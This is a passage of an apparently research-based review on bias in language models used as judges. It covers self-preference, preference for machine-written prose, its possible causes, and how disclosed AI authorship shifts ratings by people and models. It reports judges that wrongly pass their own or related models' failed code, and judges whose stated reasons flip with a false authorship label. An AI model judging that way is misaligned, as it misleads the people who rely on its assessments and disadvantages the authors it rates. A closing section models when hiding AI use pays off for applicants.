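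The models on a panel can agree with one another and all differ from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its raw length when models were the judges and 0.44 when people were. Adding more models to the panel would not have revealed that difference. Outside models are therefore useful for detecting self-preference but not a preference for AI text. All five models in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues favored GPT-4's product descriptions, so a panel of those models would have rated the descriptions as better.

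### Pairs of about equal quality

Another approach is to remove the difference in quality before the judge sees the texts. Researchers can do this statistically, as Xu and colleagues did for résumés, but only for differences they measured. Yang and colleagues instead selected pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points, the smallest step on the scale.

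Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the model chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, the model compared two equally good answers by other models, one of which the researchers had designated in advance as the target. Self-preference is how often the model chose its own answer in both orders minus how often it chose the target in both orders.

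LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74% of the time and the targets 43%, a bias of +31 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19% of the time and the targets 42%, a bias of −23 points. Eight judges favored themselves, nine did the reverse, and three had no significant bias. A result near zero does not always mean a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero because it almost never made the same choice in both orders, regardless of who wrote the answers.

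The matching is only approximate because it relies on two models to judge quality. Yang and colleagues had three experts sort 1,000 answers, deliberately chosen as close cases, into groups of equal quality. The automatic method agreed with the experts on whether a pair was equal 79.8% of the time. That is respectable for difficult cases, but about a fifth of the labels still differed from the experts'.

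The baseline corrects for habits that affect all answers alike, such as position bias, but not for a preference for some feature that is more common in the judge's own answers. If every model preferred LongCat's style, LongCat would exceed its baseline even if it did not favor its own work in particular. To rule this out, researchers need other judges' verdicts on the same pairs. Żatuchin used such verdicts to separate a text's general appeal from its appeal to its own author.

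*Style, Not Self* (2026) reports such verdicts for computer code. Claude chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 11.8 points more often than Gemini chose Claude's when judging the same solutions. Correctness did not explain the preference, because Claude and DeepSeek still showed a combined self-preference of 11.4 points on problems where both solutions passed the tests or both failed. But Claude showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which would be surprising if it favored code simply because it had written it.

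### Human taste as the standard of quality

A comparison between human and machine writing is harder to settle. There is usually no correct answer to check against, other models may share the judge's preference, and matching the texts for quality requires a way to measure quality. Researchers mostly rely on human preferences, as Laurito and colleagues did.

Laurito and colleagues' human baseline shows that the models respond to something the readers did not value. This is a bias only if the readers would have noticed any genuine sign of quality. In their preprint, Laurito and colleagues concede that the models might be "superhuman" at picking out good products by signs that people miss, but consider a bias more likely.

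Both descriptions in the experiment were of the same product, so neither could point to a better one. The judging model may have lacked this information and used the prose as a clue to product quality. That would be sensible if products with machine-written descriptions tended to be better in real markets. They might be if careful sellers adopted AI tools first, but careless sellers might like the tools even more. We can't tell which is true from the experiment. Without evidence that machine-written descriptions go with better products, it seems reasonable to treat the preference as a mistake.

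How much weight human taste deserves depends on what the text is for. If a product description is meant to appeal to shoppers, it succeeds almost by definition when they like it. A résumé or grant proposal is evidence of whether the applicant can do the job or the project will work, and human readers often get that wrong. The argument that a model can judge better than people is also more plausible where judging takes technical skill. Chen and colleagues found that better problem solvers are better judges, which suggests that a strong model could spot an error in a proof that a teacher overlooked. This is a reason to use expert readers for the baseline and have them check the model's stated reasons, since they can confirm a real error once it is pointed out.

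Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this objection by using models from other families in place of people. They could do so because those models had no reason to share one judge's preference for its own writing. The test does not help here, because the models may well share a preference for machine prose in general.

Outcome data could show more than any comparison of preferences. Suppose an employer's LLM judge scores résumés, and the employer hires some AI-assisted applicants and some unaided ones who all scored 8 out of 10. If both groups do equally well in the job, an 8 meant the same thing for both. If the AI-assisted hires do worse, the judge overrated their résumés. If they do better, perhaps because people who write well with AI also work well with it, then the AI-written prose was a useful signal, and a comparison with human ratings would have made the judge's preference for it look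 like bias when it wasn't.

The employer would need to compare people with the same score, since the averages for all hires could differ simply because one group had higher scores. It would also have to hire a few randomly chosen applicants from below the usual cutoff to learn how the people it rejected would have performed.

For research papers, the equivalent outcome might be later citations. A conference could take papers that an LLM judge scored equally and check whether those with human-written abstracts are later cited as often as those with machine-written ones. To test the effect of the abstract itself, a publisher would have to randomly assign each paper a human or machine version, because a single paper has only one citation count. Either study would take years, and citations measure attention as well as merit.

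Outcome measures may also become less independent of the judge. If researchers find papers through AI search tools that favor machine-written abstracts, those papers will be cited more often, and the citations will seem to confirm the judge's choice. Job performance has the same weakness as a measure if a language model writes the performance reviews. It is better to measure outcomes that writing style cannot easily influence, such as whether an employee's code runs or an experiment replicates.

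## Why models favor machine-written text

In the experiments on products, abstracts and films, no one told the judges who had written each text, so something in the text itself must have influenced them. Researchers have proposed four main causes. A judge may favor text it finds predictable, text it can identify as its own, text in a style its training rewarded, or text by models that share its training. The four overlap, because a model's own writing is usually predictable to it and in its own style. An experiment that changes one often changes the others.

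### Familiarity

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprising the whole text is to the model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The negative natural logs are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.83. If the model had given each token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, the same as if there were ten equally likely tokens at every step. The same text can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another.

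*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed that models acting as judges favor their own text because it is familiar to them. The study used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a service where people compare answers from two models, and had eight of the models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

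Wataoka and colleagues could calculate the perplexity of both answers for six of the eight models. Four of these six favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these four chose an answer about as often whether they or another model had written it. All six assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. The researchers conclude that self-preference is mostly a preference for familiar text, and that a judge would favor equally familiar text from any other model just as much.

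The study could not include two models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so its test of what causes the bias omits the judge with the strongest bias. It later added several Llama models, which also responded to perplexity more than people did. But the dataset had no human ratings of those models' own answers, so it could not show whether familiarity explained their self-preference.

The study also measured perplexity but did not vary it. Predictable text may differ from surprising text in other ways, such as using stock phrases or a more regular structure. Comparing the model judges with people controls for features that both rate equally highly, but not for a feature that only models rate highly and that is correlated with low perplexity.

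Other tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Those correlations mean that perplexity accounts for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. With the difference in perplexity held constant, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Comparing across languages is an unusual test, though, because models split different languages into tokens differently.

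Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared texts of similar perplexity. Their judges marked each item on a checklist as met or not met. For code, a program could test each item, so the researchers knew the correct marks. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures and divided this by how often it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

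If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 among texts that the judge finds equally predictable. In the most predictable quarter of texts, it was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Something besides predictability therefore seems to matter for code, but the other two tasks showed little or no remaining self-preference. The code result is somewhat uncertain, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.61, and a quarter of all texts is a broad enough group that the judge's own code may still have been the most predictable within it.

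### Self-recognition

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. It does not require a sense of self, since a simple program might do it by counting words. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether this ability leads to self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarized news articles. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written and, separately, which was better.

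GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, and they also preferred their own most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. What looks like self-recognition may therefore partly be an ability to tell machine prose from human prose.

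The main evidence for a causal link between self-recognition and self-preference comes from fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task. Researchers used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels. Those that got no better at recognizing their own summaries showed little increase in bias.

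Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. Training taught the models to pick their own summary from a pair, and they may have kept doing so when asked which summary was better, because the two questions look almost the same. The unrelated tasks do not rule out this explanation, because none of them taught a model to pick its own text. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, GPT-4 favored its own worse summaries less often than it favored other models' worse summaries.

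Later studies had trouble finding self-recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested for it with a method based on the security questions banks use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers were meant to help them identify themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each model tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

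No model consistently recognized its own answers. Some did on some questions, often because their answers had an unusual format or opened with a stock phrase. When asked which answer it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's in 88% of cases, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's in only 30%. In general, weaker models claimed stronger models' answers as their own. Davidson and colleagues found much the same pattern when they asked which answer each model preferred, and concluded that the models were simply picking the answer that seemed best.

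Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found something similar in ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models read texts by all ten and tried to name the author. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these two families.

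These results suggest that a model may claim a text because it rates the text highly, rather than rating it highly because it recognizes the text as its own. That makes one result from Pombal and colleagues harder to interpret. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges claimed as their own and 0.72 for their own outputs that they did not claim. Self-recognition would produce this pattern, but so would judges claiming code that looked correct to them and then passing it for the same reason.

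Poor scores on these tests do not rule out every form of self-recognition, because a judge could respond to traces of its own style without being able to identify the author. But they make it unlikely that the judges in these studies favored texts because they had identified them as their own.

### Learned style

In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, and then gave a list. GPT-3.5 just gave a list. Both answers were accurate, but people and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may judge such cases by how closely an answer follows the habits it learned in training.

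If style drives the preference, giving both answers the same style should weaken it. *Beyond the Surface* tested this by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in either an attractive or a humorous style. It measured self-preference against the verdicts of outside models before and after the rewriting.

| Judge | New style | Self-preference before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
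| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | 30% |

Self-preference fell in all four cases but did not disappear, so the content of the answers may matter too. The two larger models had little bias to begin with. For the smaller ones, guessing could also explain the bias, because this measure counts it as self-preference when a poor judge picks its own weaker answer by chance. If the rewriting improved the weaker model's answers, the measured bias would shrink even if the judge's preference for its own writing stayed the same.

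Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing two words with synonyms made judges worse at identifying their own answers and less likely to favor their own wrong ones. This edit barely changes the content, so the result suggests that judges respond to surface cues such as word choice.

However, Roytburg and colleagues later applied their control to the same kind of reading questions and found that two of the three judges had no self-preference to remove. Qwen2.5-7B backed its own wrong answers 30.0% of the time, 6.5 points less often than it backed other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B also backed its own less often, by 7.6 points, and only Llama 4 Scout backed its own more often, by 6.5 points. For judges like the first two, the synonyms may have made the wrong answers slightly less fluent, and therefore less convincing regardless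 of who wrote them.

Preference training, the part of post-training that rewards answers people liked, could explain why models write in and favor the same style. If the people who rate answers tend to like a clear structure, a polite tone and full coverage, the training makes the model more likely to write that way. The model uses the same weights when it judges text, so writing in that style is both familiar to it and similar to what earned rewards before. If several companies use similar raters, or train their models on one another's output, their models could end up favoring the same style.

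This is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied preference training alone. Preference training is also supposed to teach models what people like, yet readers preferred the sellers' own product descriptions and the models did not. One possible reason is that raters mostly score answers to questions, and a style that suits a helpful answer may not suit an advertisement. A direct test would train two copies of one model to prefer opposite styles, such as terse and expansive, and have both judge the same human and machine texts.

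Preference training is probably not the only cause, since *Beyond the Surface* also found self-preference in base models, which have had no post-training. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favored its own answers by 25.6 points, while the post-trained version favored its own by only 0.2. But base models are often poor judges, so some of the 25.6 points may come from guessing. The same problem could explain why self-preference seemed to shrink as models got larger, from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. But Yang and colleagues, who compared only answers of about equal quality, found that more capable models often had more self-preference.

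*Beyond the Surface* comes closest to testing whether models trained on the same data develop the same preferences. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. When the two models judged each other's answers against their own, their self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the versions that the two companies had trained separately. The shared data may have given both models a similar style and similar standards, which would weaken each model's preference for its own answers. That similarity would not make them fairer to human writers, and it might make them agree more often in preferring machine-written text.

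### Shared lineage

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text that an older one wrote, because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges favored the answers of their own students, especially smaller students. The bias was hard to detect, particularly on subjective questions. The students wrote these answers themselves, but they had trained on data the judges wrote, so they may have inherited features of the judges' style.

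Models from one company can be related through shared training data and methods. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each judge compared answers from different families, none of which it had written. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Gemma's answers, for example, received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three, a family advantage of 8.4 percentage points.

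With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Without that control, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16.0 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers no extra support. That comparison is misleading because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

Llama's advantage was the smallest of the four. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave estimates of 3.1 to 11.5 points, but two of the four were too uncertain to rule out zero. Adding human verdicts as a measure of quality did not reduce the effect.

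Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, so judges may favor answers from their own family largely because the text is familiar. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the preference, since some other feature could make text from the same family both more predictable and more appealing. They also measured predictability over only the first 400 characters of each answer.

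Family effects were much larger in the code tests by Pombal and colleagues. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed code about 20 times as often as that of unrelated models, and failed code from gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often. When gpt-oss-120B was the judge, the ratio was 6 for its own code and 9 for GPT-5's, which would be unexpected if self-recognition were the main cause. Some of the effect may arise because strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge is more likely to miss. But on tests that both models had failed, GPT-5 still favored its own code over Claude Sonnet 4.5's by a factor of about 5.

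A similar pattern appears when models answer questions from search results. In the 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, Żatuchin found that the average bias toward the model-written passage over the search result was 0.595 when the answering model had written the passage, 0.555 when another model from the same family had, and 0.393 when a model from a different family had. Style may not be the reason, because related models may also share the factual beliefs that make a passage convincing.

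This experiment covers only what happens after the search. If a search engine uses a language model to rank passages, the familiarity explanation predicts that machine-written passages should rank higher. The prediction is weaker for factual questions, where a passage has to contain the right answer and not just read smoothly.

A model may also favor text written by other companies' models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that choosing a judge from a separate model family may not remove the bias, because developers train different models on overlapping text.

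### Which causes predict a shared taste

| Cause | Text the judge should favor | Kind of preference it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Text that is predictable to the judge | Shared taste, with some extra preference for its own text |
| Self-recognition | Text it identifies as its own | Self-preference |
| Learned style | Text in the style its training rewarded | Shared taste among models with similar training |
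| Shared lineage | Text by relatives and students | Preference for a model family |

A preference for familiar text appears to predict both a general preference for machine prose and some self-preference. Models tend to write likely words, and words that are likely to one model are often likely to others trained on similar text. Most judges should therefore find machine prose more predictable than human prose, and each should find its own prose the most predictable.

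In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, all five models favored GPT-4's product descriptions but showed no detectable self-preference. Self-recognition cannot explain a preference that every judge shares. Learned style fits the result well. Familiarity also fits if the models' descriptions were about equally predictable to all five judges and much more predictable than the sellers' descriptions. Researchers could check this on the open models among the five by calculating the descriptions' perplexities.

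An experiment that varies perplexity itself would be more convincing. Researchers could prepare several versions of each seller's description with the same facts, have people confirm that the versions are equally good, and select pairs that differ in perplexity but not in style. If the model judges chose the more predictable version, familiarity would be a cause in its own right. If they chose each version equally often but still preferred GPT-4's description, learned style would be the better explanation.

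## What happens when the judge is told who wrote it

The judges in the product, abstract and film experiments saw only the text. Many real readers also learn about AI use, because a journal asks for a statement on it or an applicant mentions ChatGPT in a cover letter. A disclosure penalty is the drop in ratings of the work, or in trust in the work or its author, when AI use becomes known. Researchers have found this penalty in both people and language models, and it can outweigh a preference for the machine-written text.

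### People who admit to using AI

In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants trusted people and firms less when they disclosed using AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% in these experiments when they learned that the professor graded with AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Milder wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, did not prevent the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

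In a 2026 follow-up on why trust falls, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a drop of 15%. Those who saw the disclosure also found the director less committed and less authentic, and the director's way of working less typical.

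Schilke and Reimann think that people first sense something unusual, and that this prompts their other doubts. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. But the order is hard to establish from ratings that people gave in a single sitting, and people especially expect a boss to put effort into a dismissal letter.

The penalty can also lower ratings of competence and of the work itself. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed identical computer code, and those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated advice from ChatGPT as less effective and lower in quality when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it.

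The penalty for using AI depends on the task and on who is judging, according to *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025). *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. In one, 1,215 people rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from a coworker or no help. In another, 1,718 people played hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well the candidate they chose performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it frequently were more likely to pick candidates who used it daily. The penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalized emails.

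Familiarity may therefore weaken the penalty, but young people are not always more lenient. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports that 1,030 people rated fictitious family doctors as less warm and less competent when their advertisements said they used AI. The effect was stronger among younger participants.

Some studies find no penalty. In *Man vs. machine*, an experiment on research blogs in eleven countries, participants who knew a text was AI-generated did not distrust it. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of studies on journalism, found that AI labels mostly had either no effect on credibility or an effect only under certain conditions. It suggests that readers may still believe a message while trusting its producer less. This matters for hiring, grading and grants, where the reader is partly judging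 the person.

### The same passages under true and false labels

Haverals and Martin compared how authorship labels affect people and models judging the same texts. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells a trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in each style. People and models then chose which of two passages better matched the style. In a second study, each of 14 models wrote its own versions and judged the versions by all 14. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage.

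| Judges | Writer of the AI passages | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | GPT-4 | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models | The same 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models are directly comparable because both groups judged the same passages. The 25.8 points come from passages that no human participants judged. They show that the effect does not depend on a peculiarity of GPT-4's writing.

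True labels reversed the 14 models' preference: they slightly preferred the AI passages before seeing who wrote them and clearly preferred Queneau's when told. People went from slightly preferring the AI passages to having no clear preference. The 13 models in the first study had no preference without labels, so there was none to reverse.

The label effect overstates what an author loses by disclosing AI use, because swapping the labels changes both at once. When true labels were added to unlabeled passages, GPT-4's lost 7.5 points with people and 19.6 with models. Even these figures include any gain Queneau's passages got from being labeled human.

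Queneau's fame does not seem to explain the result. The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, but the models behaved much the same when the labels read only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", or when one of them credited "an award-winning AI".

In one exercise, the label affected how models applied a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4 was supposed to write a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, without the letter e, but its attempt used the letter nine times. Models chose this passage in 11 of 38 cases under its true label and in 23 of 36 when the label credited a human. People shifted in the opposite direction, choosing it in 12 of 31 cases under the true label and 6 of 33 under the false one. These are small numbers.

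The models' explanations changed along with their choices. In the second study, swapping the labels reversed the model's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. In 96% of those reversals, at least one stated criterion that had favored one text now favored the other. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, called the translator's Cockney dialect "nearly incomprehensible" when the label credited it to an AI. A rejected author who asked such a judge for reasons might get a plausible account of the style and never learn that the label had affected the decision.

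Haverals and Martin suspect that models absorbed this bias from human writing about AI and from training that rewards deference to people, but they did not test this. Many people doubt machines when it comes to literary style, so the effect may be smaller for a product description or a technical report.

### A judge told that the work is its own

A different kind of label tells a model that it is judging its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* studied this with a task in which no model wrote any prose. The researchers prepared 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked the 20 sentences most useful for building a story. Each model did this 30 times, for 300 selections in total.

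Every model selected from the same sentences, so the wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier still identified the model from its choice of sentences 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the first experiment, the ten models scored every selection three times without labels, using a 7-point scale for originality, coherence, how well the elements depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers therefore used a statistical model, similar to Żatuchin's, that adjusted for each judge's strictness and the general quality of each model's selections. Self-preference was then 0.18 points with all ten judges, and 0.003 without Llama 4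 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

Dropping judges after seeing their scores can look like selecting for a particular result, so the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let self-preference vary by judge. Average self-preference was again indistinguishable from zero, but the judges differed considerably. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a strong tendency shared across judges than against favoritism in any single model.

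In the second experiment, each judge scored 40 pairs of selections that it had rated about equally when it wasn't told who made them. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The prompt now called a selection "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and the label was false half the time.

| Who made the selection | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
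|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the average score by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised work labeled as their own and lowered work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised work labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered work labeled as another model's.

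The researchers repeated the labeling test on generated research proposals after another model had evened out the proposals' style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1. The two tests show that models favor work credited to themselves over work credited to another model, but neither included a human label, so they do not show how a model treats disclosed AI work compared with human work.

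### Names in a filename

A label can affect the score even when it is only part of a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models rate the writing in four documents he had written. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model scored each version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10.

GPT-6.1 Sol's average score was 0.09 points lower under an AI name than under Sergey's name or a neutral filename, and Gemini 4 Argon's was 0.20 lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 0.12 higher. Popov then tested 90 AI-written texts, and all three judges scored them 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names.

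The effect of a name on a single document can be larger than these averages and is hard for an author to predict. On one of Popov's own documents, Sonnet scored the version with Claude's name 0.75 points higher than the versions with rival AI names, and on another it scored it 0.56 points lower. The effect also depends on how the judge receives the file. In one setup, Popov had to include the filenames in the prompt, and Claude's name raised Sonnet's score for one document by 0.69 points. When he uploaded the same document in a different setup, the name lowered the score by 0.28 points.

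With neutral filenames, the self-preference results for Popov's AI-written texts also differed from those for the sentence selections. After allowing for each judge's strictness and each writer's general quality, Argon scored texts by its own model family 0.55 points higher than expected and Sol 0.34 higher, while Sonnet scored its family's texts 0.28 lower. The results may differ from those for the sentence selections because these judges were reading real prose, which gave them a style to respond to. The estimates cover only three model families and may not apply to others.

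Leaving the author unnamed may also hurt a text if its rivals are all labeled as human-written. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) compared four labels and found that models ranked "Expert" first, then "Human", "LLM" and "Unknown". This is only indirect evidence, because an explicit "Unknown" differs from having no label.

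### How much AI use an author can admit

Most authors who disclose AI use report help with a task, but many experiments that label text by authorship credit all of it to a machine. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested different degrees of disclosed AI use. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and replaced only the required statement on AI use. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 0 to 10.

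Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The average differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and no 95% interval extended below −0.21. Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper under the authors' review. All six did so when it said that AI had done everything, with average drops of 0.22 to 4.12 points depending on the reviewer and the review format.

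Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top 27.4% get in. One accepted paper at a time disclosed the agent's work while the others reported no AI. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that became rejections was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than if the papers had only been reviewed again. A small drop in rating can push a paper near the cutoff below it. If every author made the same disclosure and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change.

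The test used only one wording for each level of AI use. The statement that AI did everything also lacked the usual sentence in which the authors take responsibility, and this omission may account for some of the penalty. But the results suggest that, with these reviewers, an author has little reason to hide AI proofreading and more reason to describe an agent's work as "assistance".

### Whether concealment pays

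Suppose that disclosing AI use costs an applicant d points of acceptance chance, and that exposure after hiding it costs e points. If the chance of exposure is q, hiding costs q × e on average, so concealment pays when

q < d / e.

Suppose a writer loses 8 points for disclosing AI use (d) and 20 if someone else exposes it (e). The writer then loses fewer points on average by hiding it, as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages trust more than disclosure does, so e is probably larger than d. That makes hiding riskier, but it is still the better choice for the writer's score if exposure is rare enough.

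This formula leaves out the judge's preference for machine prose because applicants who use AI get that benefit whether or not they disclose it. The preference matters when we compare them with someone who wrote unaided. If it is worth 5 points and the chance of exposure is 10%, an applicant who hides AI use scores on average 3 points higher than the unaided writer (5 − 0.1 × 20), while one who discloses it scores 3 points lower (5 − 8).

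The evidence for this ordering comes from different tasks. In one experiment, models strongly favored unlabeled product descriptions by GPT-4, but the experiment did not test disclosure. Haverals and Martin's second study measured both the blind preference and the effect of disclosure on the same texts, and found that the blind preference was small. Leysen and colleagues found no detectable penalty for ordinary assistance. The evidence for an incentive to conceal AI use is therefore strongest where the author would have to admit that AI did most of the work.

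Human readers may suspect AI use even if no one discloses it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program that had banned AI-written essays since 2023. By 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that a detector flagged as mainly AI-written. The researchers examined admission decisions from 2023 and 2024, when the program did not use detectors.

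After adjustment for the rest of the application, each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission. AI users submitted an average of 2.32 flagged essays, for a total difference of about 3.5 points. The estimate rose to about 6 points when Isley and colleagues also adjusted for essay quality, because AI had generally improved the writing.

In a separate test, admissions officers judged whether essays were AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even when the analysis adjusted for quality. The admissions figures suggest that hidden AI use can hurt an applicant's chances with experienced human readers, but they don't prove a penalty, because applicants who used AI may have differed in ways their files did not show. Disclosing AI use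 might not have helped these applicants, since they would have been admitting that they broke a rule.

People seem to change how they work depending on who will judge them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants who expected an AI to assess their writing pasted in text, a sign of outside help, twice as often as those who expected a person. This is consistent with the expectation that people will penalize AI use more than models will.

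Some authors may stay silent for fear of a penalty, but many may simply not mention AI unless someone asks. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. By contrast, all 160 papers they sampled from ICLR, a conference that requires a statement on AI use, reported using it. Some of the statements were vague, however. One said that AI had helped with "writing this paper", which could mean anything from correcting grammar to doing much of the research.

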